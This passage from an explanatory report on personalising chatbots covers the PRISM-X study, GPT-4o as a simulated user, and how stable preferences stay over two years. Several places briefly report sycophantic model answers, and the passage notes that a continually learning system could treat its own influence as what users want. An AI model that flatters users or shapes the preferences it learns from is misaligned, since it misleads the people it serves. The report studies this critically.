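But participants gave each rating minutes after the conversation, before they could find out whether the advice was any good. Some of their written wishes also point the other way. Honesty and impartiality are recurring themes, and some people asked that an AI not pretend to be a person. Kirk and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to help others, and repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment. The 2023 ratings used to train the models and the 2025 ratings used to evaluate them were both given soon after the conversation, so agreement between them cannot settle the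 question. Asking people to rate the same advice again weeks later, after acting on it, would be more informative.

Flattery also built up during conversations. When a model's answer was more sycophantic than usual, the user's next message tended to be more sycophantic too, and vice versa. A system that keeps learning from such conversations could treat the effects of its own influence as the user's preferences.

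### A ceiling on prediction

Participants both ranked and rated the four models after each conversation. The two measures agreed on the best model only 68.8% of the time, although people gave them within the same trial. Suppose someone names their true favourite with probability p each time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. The two measures then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²/3

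and 68.8% agreement gives a p of about 0.82. Even a model that knew everyone's true favourite would thus predict only about 82% of their top choices. The real limit is probably lower for choices made on another day, because a passing mood or a misread answer would affect both measures in the same way.

Inconsistent choices also pull win rates towards 50%, but they probably do not explain the near tie between the personal and pooled models. Across all pairs of models, the agreement between rankings and ratings implies that people followed their own taste about 88% of the time. Correcting for this raises the personal model's 51% win rate by less than half a percentage point. People are likely to be less consistent when choosing between two similar models, so the true correction could be somewhat larger.

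Participants' behaviour predicted their preferences much less accurately than their explicit judgements did. The model a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A chatbot that infers preferences from engagement would therefore need far more data than one that asks for comparisons. On a 100-point scale, participants also found methods based on their ratings or written instructions more acceptable (an average of 74) than methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history or demographics (an average of 53).

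### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-description and written wishes, and told it to act as that person. In one version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

| Who judged | Same favourite as the participant | Order of the four models |
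|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40.1% | personal and pooled swapped |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | same as the participants' |
| The participant, by a second measure | 68.8% | – |

The simulated rankings matched the participants' almost exactly on the models' overall popularity, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But simulated users who held their own conversations were no better at picking an individual's favourite than a guess that ignores who the person is. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and always naming the personal model would be right about 33% of the time, judging by how often it ranked first.

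Both results make sense if GPT-4o's ratings reflect people's general tastes. Its ratings favoured length, specificity and sycophancy about as much as the participants' did. That is enough to distinguish tuned models from untuned ones, but not to tell whether a model suits one person better than another, which is what personalisation research needs to measure. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, it reversed the result of the one comparison that bears on individual data.

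Some of the errors are easy to reduce. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its prompt best 45% of the time and the last only 7%, whereas the participants slightly preferred the last position. Averaging over several orders should reduce this bias. Other differences are harder to fix. The simulated users flattered the models, repeated phrases from their own profiles, and preferred stock topics such as remote work to subjects such as abortion or immigration. The models in turn gave them more opinionated and sycophantic answers than they gave real people.

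The tests of Drift, FaST, PReF and FSPO relied heavily on simulated users of this kind. Large differences between methods in those tests may well hold for real users, but a lead of a few points over a pooled model is much less certain to hold.

Better simulators than GPT-4o with a profile are possible. *HumanLM* (2026) trains one to infer a user's underlying state before replying. When 111 people wrote their own replies to a Reddit post and compared them with three simulators' versions, they found HumanLM's the most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with the one in three expected by chance. The test measured how closely the simulators matched what people write, not how well they predict which answers people prefer. *PersonaEval* (2026), a tool that tests surveys, chatbots and websites on simulated personas, leaves calibration against human data to future work.

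### Giving reasons as well as choices

A simulator may do better with a person's own decisions than with a profile. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, had 32 trained annotators compare chatbot answers, with "neutral" as a third option. A language model read one to eight examples of each annotator's judgements and predicted that person's other judgements. Its accuracy was up to 9.9 points higher with the examples than without them.

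The largest gains came when the examples included the annotator's spoken reasons for each choice, which makes sense because an explanation can carry far more information than a choice. Records of what people clicked and how long they looked often made predictions worse. However, the 9.9-point gain is the best result from many combinations of model and data, and examples from any annotator, not just the one being predicted, might help a model understand the task. The method worked least well for people who often disagreed with the consensus, whom a pooled model also serves badly.

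Knowing the right facts about a user does not guarantee a better answer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) extracted facts about people from real chatbot conversations and had annotators decide which ones mattered for a new question. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote answers using only the relevant facts. The annotators judged 54.6% of these answers no better than generic ones, while language-model judges scored the answers higher than the annotators did. Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings predicted those ratings with a correlation of only about 0.3.

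But these annotators were judging for strangers and may have missed what the actual user would have valued. Their ratings also correlated at only 0.33 with one another. The reward models' poor score may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging for someone else as much as the quality of the models.

### Preferences two years later

PRISM-X also provides rare evidence on whether learned preferences go out of date. Participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. When invited to revise it, 47% made changes, mostly small ones. Wanting guidance tailored to them was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

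This stability is notable because the participants had become much more experienced with language models. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%, and the share who used one daily rose from 5% to 32%. But people tend to endorse their own earlier statements, and a wish for honest and unbiased answers is too general to change quickly, since someone can keep it and still come to prefer shorter answers.

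The success of models tuned on 2023 ratings suggests that people's choices were fairly stable too, at least in the preferences they share. Individual tastes could still have drifted, which would have weakened the personal model without affecting the pooled one much. Kirk and colleagues could check this by asking participants to compare some of the same pairs of answers they rated in 2023. If a person's choices had changed, the old comparisons should count for less, but with only 20 of them, little would be left to learn from.
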